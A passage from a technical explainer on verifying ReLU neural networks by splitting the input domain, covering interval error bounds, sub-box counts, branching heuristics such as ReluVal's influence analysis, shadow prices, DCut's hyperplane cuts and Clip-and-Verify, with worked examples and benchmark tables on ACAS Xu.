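Wang and colleagues also write that splitting the input into $N$ parts makes the error at least $N$ times smaller. This holds for the bound on the error, but not always for the error itself. Suppose two neurons both compute $\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,1]$ and the output is their difference, which is always 0. Plain interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$. Cutting at 0 makes the result exact on the left half, but the right half still gives $[-1,1]$, so the first cut doesn't reduce the overall error. The range shrinks to $[-0.5,\,0.5]$ only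 when the verifier bisects the right half.

The same example shows that $L$ depends on the calculation, not just the function the network computes. The output never changes, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 0, but $L$ is 2. If the output layer multiplied both neurons by 1,000 before subtracting, the output would still be 0 everywhere, but $L$ would be 2,000. Wang and colleagues expect splitting to converge faster on networks with a low Lipschitz constant, but this doesn't follow with plain intervals, because large weights can increase $L$ even where their effects cancel.

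The verifier can easily compute an upper limit on $L$ by replacing every weight with its absolute value, multiplying the layers' weight matrices together and adding up the entries in the output's row. For the steering network, the absolute weights combine to 3 for $x$ and 4 for $y$, so $L=7$. With the signs left in, they combine to 1 and 2, and the network's own constant is only 3. The product can become very large in a deep network. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, so $L$ would be $3^7 = 2{,}187$ if each layer tripled the widths.

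Finding the network's exact Lipschitz constant is much harder. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, even approximating it within a fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

### Counting the sub-boxes

With $d$ inputs and $N$ parts on every side, a full cover has $N^d$ sub-boxes. Wang and colleagues' formula combines the ranges of only $N$ of them, because it pairs the first part of each side with the first part of every other side, the second with the second, and so on. Those sub-boxes lie along a diagonal and leave most of the input box uncovered. For $x-y$ with both inputs in $[0,1]$, the true range is $[-1,1]$, but the diagonal sub-boxes give $[-1/N,\,1/N]$. With $N=100$, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.01, although the output can reach 1. This looks like a notation error, since ReluVal keeps both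 halves of every box it cuts, and the argument above works only if the sub-boxes cover the whole input box.

In the steering example, precision grows with the number of sub-boxes. The input box has sides of 2 and 4, so splitting each side into $N$ equal parts gives sub-boxes with sides of $2/N$ and $4/N$. Plain intervals overestimate the maximum on each sub-box by the sum of its sides, $6/N$. The sub-box at the corner $x=6$, $y=5$ has the highest range. Its true maximum is 16, so the computed upper limit is $16+6/N$.

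| Parts per side | Sub-boxes | Computed upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 16.75 |

Halving the error takes four times as many sub-boxes. The overestimate at the lower end is also $6/N$, so the total excess is $12/N$. The theorem's bound is $2\cdot7\cdot4/N = 56/N$, almost five times as much. The bound is loose mainly because it allows for the whole width of a sub-box's range being error, although much of that width is real variation in the output.

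How many sub-boxes a proof needs depends on the margin $m$, the distance between the network's true worst-case output on the box and the limit that the property sets. The proof succeeds once the excess is at most $m$. The theorem guarantees this when $N$ reaches $2Lw/m$, so the worst-case number of sub-boxes, apart from rounding $N$ up to a whole number, is

$$\left(\frac{2Lw}{m}\right)^d.$$

If the property limits the output on one side only, the error at the other end doesn't matter, so half as many parts per side are enough. This divides the number of sub-boxes by $2^d$. The table shows both counts for $2Lw/m = 8$.

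| Inputs | Limits on both sides | Limit on one side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| 10 | about $10^9$ | about $10^6$ |
| 784 | about $10^{708}$ | about $10^{472}$ |

The number of sub-boxes depends only on $d$ and the ratio. Doubling the width of the box, doubling the Lipschitz constant of the calculation, or halving the margin each multiplies the number by $2^d$. If the ratio is 1 or less, one box is enough however many inputs there are. Range calculations can succeed on images because the permitted change to each pixel is small enough that no cutting is necessary. Once the box is too wide for that, cutting each of 784 inputs once would make $2^{784}$ sub-boxes, or about $10^{236}$.

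ReluVal's results on handwritten digits fit this pattern. It proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when every pixel could change by up to 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. The share then fell quickly towards zero as the limit rose, partly because more runs timed out. (Some of the remaining images presumably do have violations at the larger limits, so the fall isn't entirely the method's fault.)

By contrast, very fine splitting is practical when only one input varies. Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs of an ACAS Xu network and let the distance to the intruder vary from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal split this range into 262,144 pieces, each about 0.04 feet long if they are equal. It found that the property holds up to 6,402.36 feet and that violations begin beyond that distance. Splitting all five inputs this finely would take $2^{90}$ pieces, or about $10^{27}$.

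A similar count applies to finding violations. Suppose the worst output exceeds the limit by $v$, and let $\Lambda$ be the network's own Lipschitz constant. The midpoint of the sub-box that contains the worst input differs from that input by at most $w/(2N)$ in each coordinate, so the output at the midpoint is at most $\Lambda w/(2N)$ lower. When $N$ exceeds $\Lambda w/(2v)$, the output at the midpoint also exceeds the limit, and a verifier that tests midpoints finds a counterexample. Narrow spikes like the one in the earlier sampling example have a large $\Lambda$, so they are hard to find this way.

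### Cutting only where it is necessary

The count $N^d$ applies when the verifier makes every sub-box equally small. Branch and bound instead splits only the sub-boxes that it can't yet decide. The next table compares the two approaches on the steering example, using plain intervals and exact arithmetic. Branch and bound here always halves the range of the input that changes the output more across the sub-box, choosing $x$ if they tie.

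| Limit on the steering angle | Margin | Sub-boxes in an even grid | Sub-boxes with adaptive cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 17 | 1 | 36 | 6 |
| 16.125 | 1/8 | 2,304 | 20 |
| 16.015625 | 1/64 | 147,456 | 35 |

When the margin falls from 1/8 to 1/64, the even grid needs 64 times as many sub-boxes, while adaptive cutting needs only 15 additional ones. For the limit of 20, two sub-boxes are enough, although the theorem's worst-case formula gives $14^2 = 196$.

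Adaptive cutting works well here because the output reaches 16 only at one corner and falls steadily away from it. A sub-box twice as far from the corner can have twice the error, so it can be twice as wide. Each halving of the margin then adds only a fixed number of small sub-boxes near the corner. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its maximum on a box will often be at a single point, with the output falling away in every direction as it does here. But the number of sub-boxes added per halving rises exponentially with the number of inputs, because they have to surround that point in $d$ dimensions.

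If the output is close to its worst value over a large part of the box, adaptive cutting saves much less. Suppose both hidden neurons computed $x+y$ and the output were their difference, which is always 0. On every sub-box, plain intervals would overestimate the output's maximum by the sum of the sub-box's side lengths. To prove that the output is at most $m$, the verifier would have to make every sub-box equally small, producing the even grid.

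### Errors that shrink faster than the box

*On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981) gives the general rule that the error of plain interval evaluation grows linearly with the width of the box. For smooth functions, another calculation, the centred form, can make the error fall with the square of the width, and the paper credits R. E. Moore with examples of this. The centred form takes the function's value at the midpoint of the box and adds a range for the change on either side, which is the range of slopes multiplied by the distance from the midpoint.

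Plain interval arithmetic overestimates the width of the output range of $x-x^2$ on $[0.125,\,0.375]$ by 0.25, because it treats $x$ and $x^2$ as independent. The centred form uses the value at the midpoint, 0.1875, and the slope $1-2x$, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The output is therefore within $0.75\times0.125$ of 0.1875, which overestimates the width by only 0.0625. Halving the width of the box around the same midpoint halves the plain error to 0.125 and reduces the centred error to a quarter, about 0.016.

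An error is first-order if it is proportional to the sub-box's width, and second-order if it is proportional to the width squared. In an even grid, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many parts per side if the error is first-order, but only 10 times as many if it is second-order. With five inputs, this means $10^{10}$ times as many sub-boxes for a first-order error and $10^5$ times as many for a second-order error.

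Linear relaxation has second-order error on a smooth activation function. The slope of $\tanh$ changes at a rate of at most about 0.77, so over a range of width $w$ its graph deviates from the line joining its ends by at most $0.77\,w^2/8$, or about $0.1\,w^2$. The error is first-order for a ReLU neuron whose range is centered on 0, because the kink at 0 leaves a gap of $w/4$ between the graph and the line joining its ends, however narrow the range becomes.

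However, a ReLU adds no error when its input range doesn't cross zero, and Li and colleagues point out that weighted sums have exact linear relaxations. A verifier that carries linear formulas therefore gets an exact range on any sub-box without unstable neurons, and never needs to split that sub-box again. Either the range satisfies the property, or the corner of the sub-box that produces the violating bound is a counterexample.

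A sub-box needs further cutting only if a neuron changes phase inside it. If the change happens along a flat surface parallel to a face of the box, that surface passes through $N^{d-1}$ of the $N^d$ sub-boxes, or a fraction $1/N$. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons. With eight parts per side, one such surface would cross 4,096 of 32,768 sub-boxes, so as few as eight surfaces could touch every sub-box. Exactness therefore probably helps little at first and much more once the sub-boxes are small.

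Repeatedly halving a box may also never place a cut exactly on the kink. In the earlier example $g(x)=\max(0,x)-x/2$, one cut was enough because the midpoint of $[-1,1]$ is 0. On $[-1,2]$, the midpoints are 0.5, then −0.25, then 0.125, and no number of halvings reaches 0. One sub-box always contains the kink in its interior, and ReluVal's lower limit there is $-b/2$, where $b$ is the sub-box's right-hand end. ReluVal therefore needs seven cuts and eight sub-boxes to prove that $g$ stays above −0.01, although the true minimum is 0.

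### When does a tighter range repay its cost?

A tighter range calculation that takes $c$ times as long per box reduces the total running time only if it cuts the number of sub-boxes by a factor of more than $c$. Each complete round of bisection doubles the number of sub-boxes, so the tighter method has to save more than $\log_2 c$ rounds.

The extra precision this requires depends on the number of inputs, $d$. If a method halves the first-order error on sub-boxes of a given size, the verifier can make the sub-boxes twice as wide on every side and needs $2^d$ times fewer of them. A method that takes $c$ times as much computation per sub-box must therefore reduce the error by a factor of $c^{1/d}$ to keep the total computation the same. The table applies this rule to ACAS Xu, using the earlier counts of about 2, 12 and 200 forward passes for plain intervals, symbolic intervals and backward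 substitution.

| Change of method | Cost per box rises by a factor of | Rounds of bisection to save | Reduction in error to break even, with five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to symbolic intervals | 6 | 2.6 | 30% |
| Symbolic intervals to backward substitution | 17 | 4.1 | 43% |
| Plain intervals to backward substitution | 100 | 6.6 | 60% |

With only one varying input, switching from plain to symbolic intervals would have to reduce the error by 83%. So precision becomes more valuable as the number of inputs grows, provided the proof requires splitting the input domain.

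Wang and colleagues reported that symbolic intervals reduced error by 85.67%, or about sevenfold. By the rule above, with five inputs this would mean about $7^5$, or 17,000, times fewer sub-boxes. Each calculation takes six times as long, so the speed-up would be about 2,800, a time saving of 99.96%. The measured saving was 99.99%, which is close for such a crude calculation, especially as the reduction in error varies with the size of the box.

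Wang and colleagues also found that symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by 49.28%. This is consistent with a time saving of 99.99%, because each extra level can double the number of sub-boxes. That saving means a speed-up of about 10,000 (rounding allows anything from roughly 6,700 to 20,000). Since each symbolic calculation took about six times as long, the number of sub-boxes must have fallen by a factor of about 60,000, which is 16 levels in an evenly grown tree. If 16 levels were 49.28% of the average depth, the tree would have been about 32 levels deep with plain intervals, or roughly 5 billion sub-boxes, and about 16 levels deep with symbolic ones, or roughly 80,000.

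These are estimates from the percentages, because Wang and colleagues don't give the numbers of sub-boxes, and real bisection trees are uneven. By the same calculation, two other optimisations in the same table imply starting depths of about 43 and 54 levels, if they leave the computation per sub-box unchanged. The estimates therefore agree only roughly, but under all of them the symbolic intervals reduced the number of sub-boxes by far more than the break-even factor of six.

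In shallow trees, however, a more precise calculation can make the proof slower. If the plain version needs an average depth of only four, it has at most 16 sub-boxes, and reducing these to four doesn't make up for a calculation that takes six times as long on each.

A verifier can run the fast calculation on every sub-box and the slow one only where the fast one fails to decide. If the slow calculation takes $c$ times as long and the fast one decides a fraction $p$ of the sub-boxes, the average time per sub-box is that of $1+(1-p)c$ fast calculations. This is less than $c$, the time for the slow calculation alone, whenever $p$ is greater than $1/c$. On an ACAS Xu network, trying plain intervals before backward substitution therefore saves time if they decide more than about 1% of the sub-boxes.

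Hardware also affects when splitting further is better than computing tighter bounds. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a GPU, so it can prove many properties with coarse bounds on tiny sub-boxes.

### A limit that applies to every algorithm

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that, under a standard but unproven assumption, no algorithm can prevent the worst-case running time from growing as a power whose exponent is the number of inputs, even if it searches the input box by some method other than bisection.

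The paper starts from an exact algorithm that works with the network's linear regions, the parts of the input space where no neuron changes phase. It goes through the layers one at a time:

1. Start with the whole input space as a single region.
2. Within each region, every neuron of the next layer changes phase along a flat surface. Cut the region along these surfaces, which gives at most about $n^d$ pieces for a layer of $n$ neurons.
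3. Keep the pieces that have full dimension and repeat step 2 for the next layer.
4. In each final region the network is linear, so check the property there with linear programs.

With $h$ hidden layers, there are at most about $n^{hd}$ regions. For an ACAS Xu network this gives $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$, compared with $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) phase patterns. The count doesn't depend on the margin or the Lipschitz constant, so the algorithm finishes even when the network's worst output is exactly at the limit, where bisection may run forever.

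The assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ time, meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. This is stronger than the usual belief that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm with running time $2^{\sqrt n}$ would contradict the hypothesis but not the usual belief. For 10,000 variables, that running time is $2^{100}$ instead of $2^{10{,}000}$.

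Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can verify all networks of a fixed depth in time $\rho(d)\cdot S^{o(d)}$, where $S$ is the size of the problem in bits and $\rho$ is any function of the number of inputs $d$. This rules out an algorithm that takes $2^d S^3$ steps, for example, because its power of $S$ doesn't grow with $d$. The paper therefore calls enumeration essentially optimal. The qualifier is needed because the theorem does not exclude a running time of $S^{d/10}$, whose exponent also grows linearly with $d$ but which would be enormously faster in practice.

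The proof for one hidden layer turns a graph problem into a network. The graph's nodes have $k$ colours, and the problem is to decide whether one can choose a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has one input per colour. Each node corresponds to a number on its colour's input, where three ReLU neurons make the output rise in a narrow spike of height 1. For each edge, three more neurons make a spike wherever two inputs add up to the sum of that edge's two node numbers. No two pairs of numbers have the same sum. If a suitable choice exists, the output reaches $k+\binom{k}{2}$, because a spike for every colour and every pair of colours is at its peak. Otherwise, the output is always at least 1 lower.

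Bisection would do poorly on these networks because the ratio $2Lw/m$ grows with the size of the graph, and the worst-case count raises that ratio to the power of the number of inputs. The ratio grows because the spikes for the nodes, which have a slope of 8, are located at numbers that can grow with the cube of the number of nodes.

Depth can cause the same difficulty even with only one input. The paper shows that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard for single-input networks if the number of layers can grow. A simple example shows how depth can make a function complicated. The network $2\max(0,x)-4\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Each further application of the network to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so 20 applications give a function with about half a million peaks and slopes of about a million.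 The exponent $d$ in the worst-case count is only 1, but $L$ is at least a million.

Like the earlier hardness results, the theorem doesn't show how long it will take to verify a trained network, because its proof uses networks whose weights were set by hand to make narrow spikes. A trained network with five inputs could have a ratio $2Lw/m$ of 3, which gives a worst-case count of 243 sub-boxes, or a ratio of 3,000, which gives about $2\times10^{17}$.

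## Which input should be cut, and where?

In the steering example, one cut of $y$ narrowed the output range to $[2,20]$, so plain intervals could prove that the angle never exceeds 20. One cut of $x$ is not enough. Cutting $x$ at 5 gives $[1,20]$ on the lower half and $[2,21]$ on the upper half, so the combined range is $[1,21]$ and the proof fails.

Further cuts of $x$ don't help. The sub-box that contains the worst corner has $x$ between $6-w$ and 6 and $y$ still between 1 and 5. Its computed upper limit is $27-(7-w) = 20+w$, which stays above 20 however small $w$ is.

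A wasted cut can double the work by leaving two sub-boxes that are each as hard to decide as the original. If only two of a network's five inputs matter to a proof and each must be cut into eight parts, cutting those two gives 64 sub-boxes, while cutting all five into eight parts gives 32,768.

### Cutting the input that moves the output most

The simplest rule is to halve the longest edge of the box, which Li and colleagues call naive branching. It only requires comparing side lengths, and in the steering example it correctly splits $y$ (length 4) rather than $x$ (length 2).

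This rule's weakness is that it depends on the units. If the same network took the angle as input in units ten times as large, the side for $y$ would be 0.4 long. The verifier would then cut $x$ three times before cutting $y$, and the proof would take five sub-boxes instead of two. In ACAS Xu, distances run up to 60,760 feet and angles cover only about 6.3 radians, so the rule makes sense only after the inputs are rescaled.

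ReluVal avoids this problem by multiplying each side length by a bound on the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with that input. Wang and colleagues call the method influence analysis. It works as follows:

1. While computing the neuron ranges, record the possible slopes of every ReLU. The slope is 1 if the neuron is always active, 0 if it is always inactive, and anywhere in $[0,1]$ if it is unstable.
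2. Start from the weights of the output layer and work back to the inputs, multiplying by each layer's slopes and weights with interval arithmetic. This gives a range for the gradient with respect to each input.
3. Multiply the largest absolute value in each gradient range by the length of that input's side.
4. Halve the input with the largest product.

In the steering example both neurons are active, so the gradients are exactly $2-1=1$ for $x$ and $3-1=2$ for $y$. Multiplying each gradient by the side length gives $1\cdot2=2$ for $x$ and $2\cdot4=8$ for $y$, so the verifier cuts $y$. Changing an input's units doesn't affect the choice, because if its side becomes ten times shorter, its gradient becomes ten times larger.

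(The pseudocode that Wang and colleagues give for step 3 uses only the upper end of the gradient range. That would undervalue an input that strongly lowers the output, but their formula takes the absolute value.)

The backward pass computes two numbers wherever an ordinary gradient computes one, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes for each output. On an ACAS Xu network, a symbolic-interval calculation for one output takes as much computation as 12 forward passes, so the backward pass adds about a sixth.

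In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported that influence analysis reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%, a speed-up of about 25 times. They describe the baseline in the text as cutting the inputs in a fixed sequence, but in the table's caption as naive interval analysis, so it isn't entirely clear how much of the time saving comes from influence analysis alone.

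α,β-CROWN can make a similar choice with almost no extra computation. Its backward substitution has already produced a linear lower bound on the output, $a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d+b$. The rule that Li and colleagues call smart branching halves the input with the largest value of

$$|a_i|\,(u_i-l_i),$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the input's limits. This takes one multiplication per input. They often prefer it to halving the longest edge, but note that it doesn't always give better results.

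### Replacing a range by its end points

The gradient ranges can also make some cuts unnecessary. If the range for an input is entirely positive or entirely negative, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases anywhere in the box, so the output's extremes occur at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal then replaces the input's range with its two end points. This leaves two problems, each with one fewer varying input, and neither needs a cut along that input.

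In the steering example, the output rises with both inputs, so only the four corners of the box need checking. The largest output at the corners is 16, which proves the property without any cut.

Checking the signs takes almost no time once the gradient ranges are available, but Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the average running time by only 16.91% and the average depth by about half a percent. This is probably because unstable neurons widen the gradient ranges. For $g(x)=\max(0,x)-x/2$ on $[-1,1]$, the gradient range is $[-0.5,\,0.5]$, which contains both signs, so the check cannot show that $g$ is monotonic. In a deep network many such ranges combine, and by the time the sub-boxes are small enough for the signs to be certain, the output range may already be narrow enough to decide the property.

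### Cutting where the error arises

A large gradient shows that an input moves the output, but not that cutting this input will make the computed range more accurate. Take

$$f(x,y) = 10x + \max(0,y) - \tfrac{y}{2}$$

with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, and let the property limit the output to 11. The true maximum is 10.5. ReluVal's symbolic intervals handle $10x$ exactly, but the unstable neuron raises the computed upper limit to 11.5.

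The influence rule gives $x$ a score of $10\cdot2=20$ and $y$ a score of $0.5\cdot2=1$, so it cuts $x$ five times before its score falls below 1. Each cut verifies the lower half, but the upper half still has a computed limit of 11.5 because cutting $x$ has no effect on the unstable neuron. The verifier then cuts $y$ at 0, which makes the neuron stable on both sides and lowers the limit to 10.5. The proof takes seven sub-boxes, whereas cutting $y$ first would have taken two. α,β-CROWN's bound-based rule would rank the two inputs in the same order. Using the end points would avoid the problem here because the output always rises with $x$, but it wouldn't if the gradient with respect to $x$ changed sign.

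Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) argue against gradient rules on these grounds in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*. They add that the gradient bound can be very loose, and that the network may reach its steepest slope only in a tiny part of the box. Their rule instead estimates how much each cut would tighten the relaxations of the unstable neurons.

The method computes neuron ranges with linear programs, using the triangle relaxation. A shadow price is the rate at which the best value of a linear program changes when one of its constraints moves. Halving an input means moving one face of the box to the middle, so the shadow price of that face gives an estimate of how far each neuron's limits would move. The procedure is:

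1. Solve the linear programs for the neuron ranges. The solver returns the shadow prices along with the solution.
2. Work forwards through the layers to find how each neuron's limits respond to a change in each face of the box. The calculation has to include the earlier neurons, because their ranges determine the triangles used for the later ones.
3. For each input $i$, estimate the limits $l$ and $u$ that every neuron would have in one of the two halves.
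4. Add up the remaining error over all the neurons:

$$L(i) = \sum_{\text{neurons}} \max(0,u)\cdot\max(0,-l).$$

5. Halve the input with the smallest $L(i)$.

Each unstable neuron adds $-lu$ to the sum, which is twice the area of the triangle around its ReLU, and stable neurons add nothing. In the example above, cutting $x$ leaves the sum at $1\cdot1=1$, while cutting $y$ reduces it to 0, so the rule chooses $y$ immediately.

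Step 2 gives only an estimate, because shadow prices measure the effect of small movements of a face, and halving a side is a large one. A bad estimate can lead to a poor cut but not to a false proof, since the verifier recomputes the ranges on each half.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared this rule with gradient-based cutting on the ten ACAS Xu properties, without parallel processing and with a three-hour limit per network. The table shows the eight properties they could compare completely. For property 2, it includes only the networks that both versions solved.

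| Property | Networks | Boxes examined, gradient rule | Boxes examined, shadow prices | Time relative to gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 30 | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The shadow-price rule also settled property 6, on which the gradient rule timed out, and property 2 on two more networks. Neither rule finished property 7. The improvement is clear but mostly modest, except on properties 3 and 8. Property 8 has a counterexample, so the number of boxes depends partly on how soon the search happens to reach the region containing it.

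The shadow prices take little extra time to compute once the verifier has solved the linear programs. The rule therefore suits a verifier that already solves such programs for every box, but it would be far too slow to add to one that uses symbolic intervals.

### Cutting along a neuron's own boundary

All these rules cut at the midpoint, which is often not the best place. For the function $g$ on $[-1,2]$, repeated halving never cuts exactly at the kink at 0, so a neuron is always unstable on one of the sub-boxes. A single cut at 0 makes both parts exact.

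With one input, the verifier could simply move the cut. With several inputs, a neuron usually changes phase along a surface that isn't parallel to any side of the box. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes

$$x + \max(0,\,y-x)$$

for $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. The output is the larger of the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Plain intervals give an upper limit of 2, and Neurify's linear relaxation gives 1.5.

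Cutting parallel to the axes can never prove the limit of 1. Consider the sub-box in the corner where both inputs reach 1, with side lengths $h$ and $k$. The difference $y-x$ ranges from $-k$ to $h$, so the neuron is unstable, and the relaxation gives an upper limit of

$$1+\frac{hk}{h+k}.$$

The excess shrinks as the sub-box gets smaller but never reaches 0. A single cut along the diagonal $y=x$ removes it, because the output is $y$ on one side and $x$ on the other.

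A flat surface like this diagonal is called a hyperplane, whatever the number of inputs. Two earlier methods had a related aim. DISCO divides the input space into convex pieces on which the network is linear, and LayerSAR splits and refines the problem layer by layer. The difficulty with cutting along a hyperplane is that the pieces are no longer boxes, while symbolic range calculations need a lower and an upper limit for each input. Hjort and Rezine get around this by changing the coordinates. Their tool, DCut, handles an undecided region as follows:

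1. Choose an unstable neuron. DCut works backwards from the output and scores the neurons by their ranges and weights.
2. Take the neuron's lower and upper formulas in terms of the inputs. Where the lower formula is at least 0, the neuron must be active. Where the upper formula is at most 0, it must be inactive. If the two formulas differ, there can be a third region between these, in which the neuron may still be unstable.
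3. For each region that isn't empty, choose new coordinates, one of which is proportional to the formula. The cut then becomes an ordinary limit on that coordinate.
4. Use small linear programs to find a box in the new coordinates that contains the region.
5. Put the change of coordinates in front of the network as an additional linear layer, and compute the neuron ranges as usual.
6. Keep any tighter ranges found earlier, since they remain valid on a smaller region. Then run the calculation again in the original coordinates with the improved ranges.

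In the example, the new coordinates are $x'=(y-x)/\sqrt2$ and $y'=(y+x)/\sqrt2$. The region with $y \ge x$ is a triangle of area ½, but its bounding box in the new coordinates has area 1. This box includes the point $x=0.5$, $y=1.5$, which lies outside the original input box, so the first calculation still gives an upper limit of 1.5.

DCut's second calculation, in step 6, makes the upper bound exact. The neuron is active throughout this triangle, so the output simplifies to $x+(y-x)=y$, whose maximum on the original box is 1. The same method works for the other triangle, so the proof needs only two regions.

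A cut guarantees a stable phase only for the chosen neuron, and only in the active and inactive regions. DCut is sound if the range calculations and the cuts are sound, but it isn't guaranteed to finish. The linear programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so on ACAS Xu each has five variables instead of hundreds. Even so, each cut takes much longer than halving a side.

Hjort and Rezine tested DCut only on the ACAS Xu networks and only against ReluVal. DCut examined fewer regions in 93.53% of the cases. On one network, it proved property 1 with 17,532 final regions, 35 times fewer than ReluVal's 621,592. In one case for property 3, it needed 64 regions, about 500 times fewer than ReluVal's 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the cases. Even so, 90.62% of its runs took less than ten seconds, and the longest took about 146 seconds.

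The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tilted cuts. DCut uses Neurify's linear relaxation, while ReluVal as published in 2018 drops the formulas of unstable neurons, so some of the reduction may come from tighter ranges. The results for shadow prices suggest that tighter ranges can have a large effect. With linear programs, Rubies-Royo and colleagues needed an average of about 100 boxes per network on property 1, even though they cut parallel to the axes.

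DCut's advantage also varied by property. It examined fewer regions in every case for property 3 and in 86.36% of cases for property 1. Hjort and Rezine suspect that tilted cuts help most when the correctness of the output depends on a strong relation between several inputs. They suggest using a faster method on most problems and switching to DCut for these.

### Shrinking a sub-box before cutting it

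A range calculation that fails to prove the property on a whole sub-box may still prove it on part of the sub-box. *Clip-and-Verify* discards that part before the next cut. This can save work, for example, on the network that computes the larger of $x$ and $y$ if the property now limits the output to 1.2.

On the full box, Neurify's relaxation bounds the output from above by $(x+y+1)/2$, so a violation would require $x+y>1.4$. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be greater than 0.4. The verifier can therefore shrink the box to $[0.4,\,1]$ in each direction, which removes 64% of its area.

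The neuron's range is narrower on the smaller box, so the upper formula falls to $(x+y+0.6)/2$. A violation now requires both inputs to be greater than 0.8. A third calculation, with both inputs in $[0.8,\,1]$, gives an upper limit of 1.1 and completes the proof. The verifier has made three range calculations and no cuts, whereas halving the longest edge would have taken seven calculations and ended with four sub-boxes.

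Shrinking works less well when the margin is small. With a limit of 1.01, each round would shorten the sides by only 0.02, and finishing without cuts would take 50 calculations. Combining shrinking with cuts is therefore better.

The general formula is short. Suppose a violation requires $a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d+c\le0$. If $a_i$ is positive, the input $x_i$ can be no larger than

$$\frac{-c-\sum_{j\ne i}\min(a_jx_j)}{a_i},$$

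where each minimum is over the current range of $x_j$. If $a_i$ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. For a single constraint, this produces the smallest box that contains all the remaining points. *Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping, and the amount of arithmetic grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

The order of shrinking and cutting also matters. Shrinking the box to $[0.4,\,1]$ in each direction leaves an area of 0.36. If the verifier first cuts the original box at $x=0.5$ and then applies the constraint $x+y>1.4$ to each half, the left half shrinks to $x\in[0.4,\,0.5]$, $y\in[0.9,\,1]$, and the two halves have a total area of 0.31. The constraint removes more after the cut because the inputs have less room to offset one another within each half.

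The shrunken box keeps only part of the information in the constraint. A neuron that computes $x+y$ has a lower limit of 0.8 on the box $[0.4,\,1]\times[0.4,\,1]$, although the constraint requires $x+y \ge 1.4$. *Clip-and-Verify* therefore also applies the constraint directly to the formulas of selected neurons, a step it calls complete clipping.

With one constraint, this calculation needs no general linear-program solver. To minimize a neuron's formula, the verifier can set each input to the end of its range that gives the lowest value and check the constraint. If the constraint fails, the verifier moves inputs back, starting with those that restore the constraint with the smallest increase in the formula. With several constraints, it adjusts for one at a time. In one comparison, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round. The Gurobi solver, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for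 similar accuracy.

The next table gives the number of sub-problems and the total time on three competition problem sets. The stability set concerns neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for use in computer systems.

| Problem set | No shrinking | Shrink, then cut | Cut, then shrink | With neuron bounds tightened too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million, 281 s | 3.12 million, 151 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
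| Stability (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.69 million, 1,194 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

On ACAS Xu, cutting first and then shrinking reduced the number of sub-problems by 64%, and also tightening the neuron bounds brought the reduction to 79%. The times without shrinking come from the 2024 competition report, so different hardware may account for some of the apparent speed-up.

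The last two columns give a cleaner comparison. On the stability problems, tightening the neuron bounds made each sub-problem take about 11 times as long but cut their number by a factor of 12, so the total time fell slightly. On ACAS Xu, each sub-problem took 1.9 times as long, and their number fell by a factor of only 1.7. On nn4sys, each took 2.6 times as long, their number fell by only 7%, and the total time more than doubled. Relaxed clipping is the safer default because it reduced both the number of sub-problems and the reported time on all three sets.

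For some harder problems, the proof finished only with the additional tightening. One task was to prove the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN didn't finish within three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion sub-problems with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished within the limit, after 29 hours.

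## When is it better to split neurons than inputs?

Splitting neurons usually works better than splitting inputs on image classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs, but usually works no better on networks with only a few inputs. In a neuron split, the verifier treats the neuron's active and inactive cases as two separate problems and records each case as a linear constraint. DCut also cuts the input space along the surface where a neuron changes phase, but it then has to enclose each piece in a new box, whereas a neuron split keeps the original box.

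### How a neuron split works

Take the network

$$f(x,y) = \max(0,\,x+y) - \tfrac{x+y}{2}$$

with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, and let the property require that the output never falls below $-0.1$. The output equals half the absolute value of $x+y$, so its true minimum is 0. ReluVal's symbolic intervals replace the unstable neuron's lower bound with 0 and give a lower limit of $-1$, which doesn't decide the property. A neuron split goes as follows:

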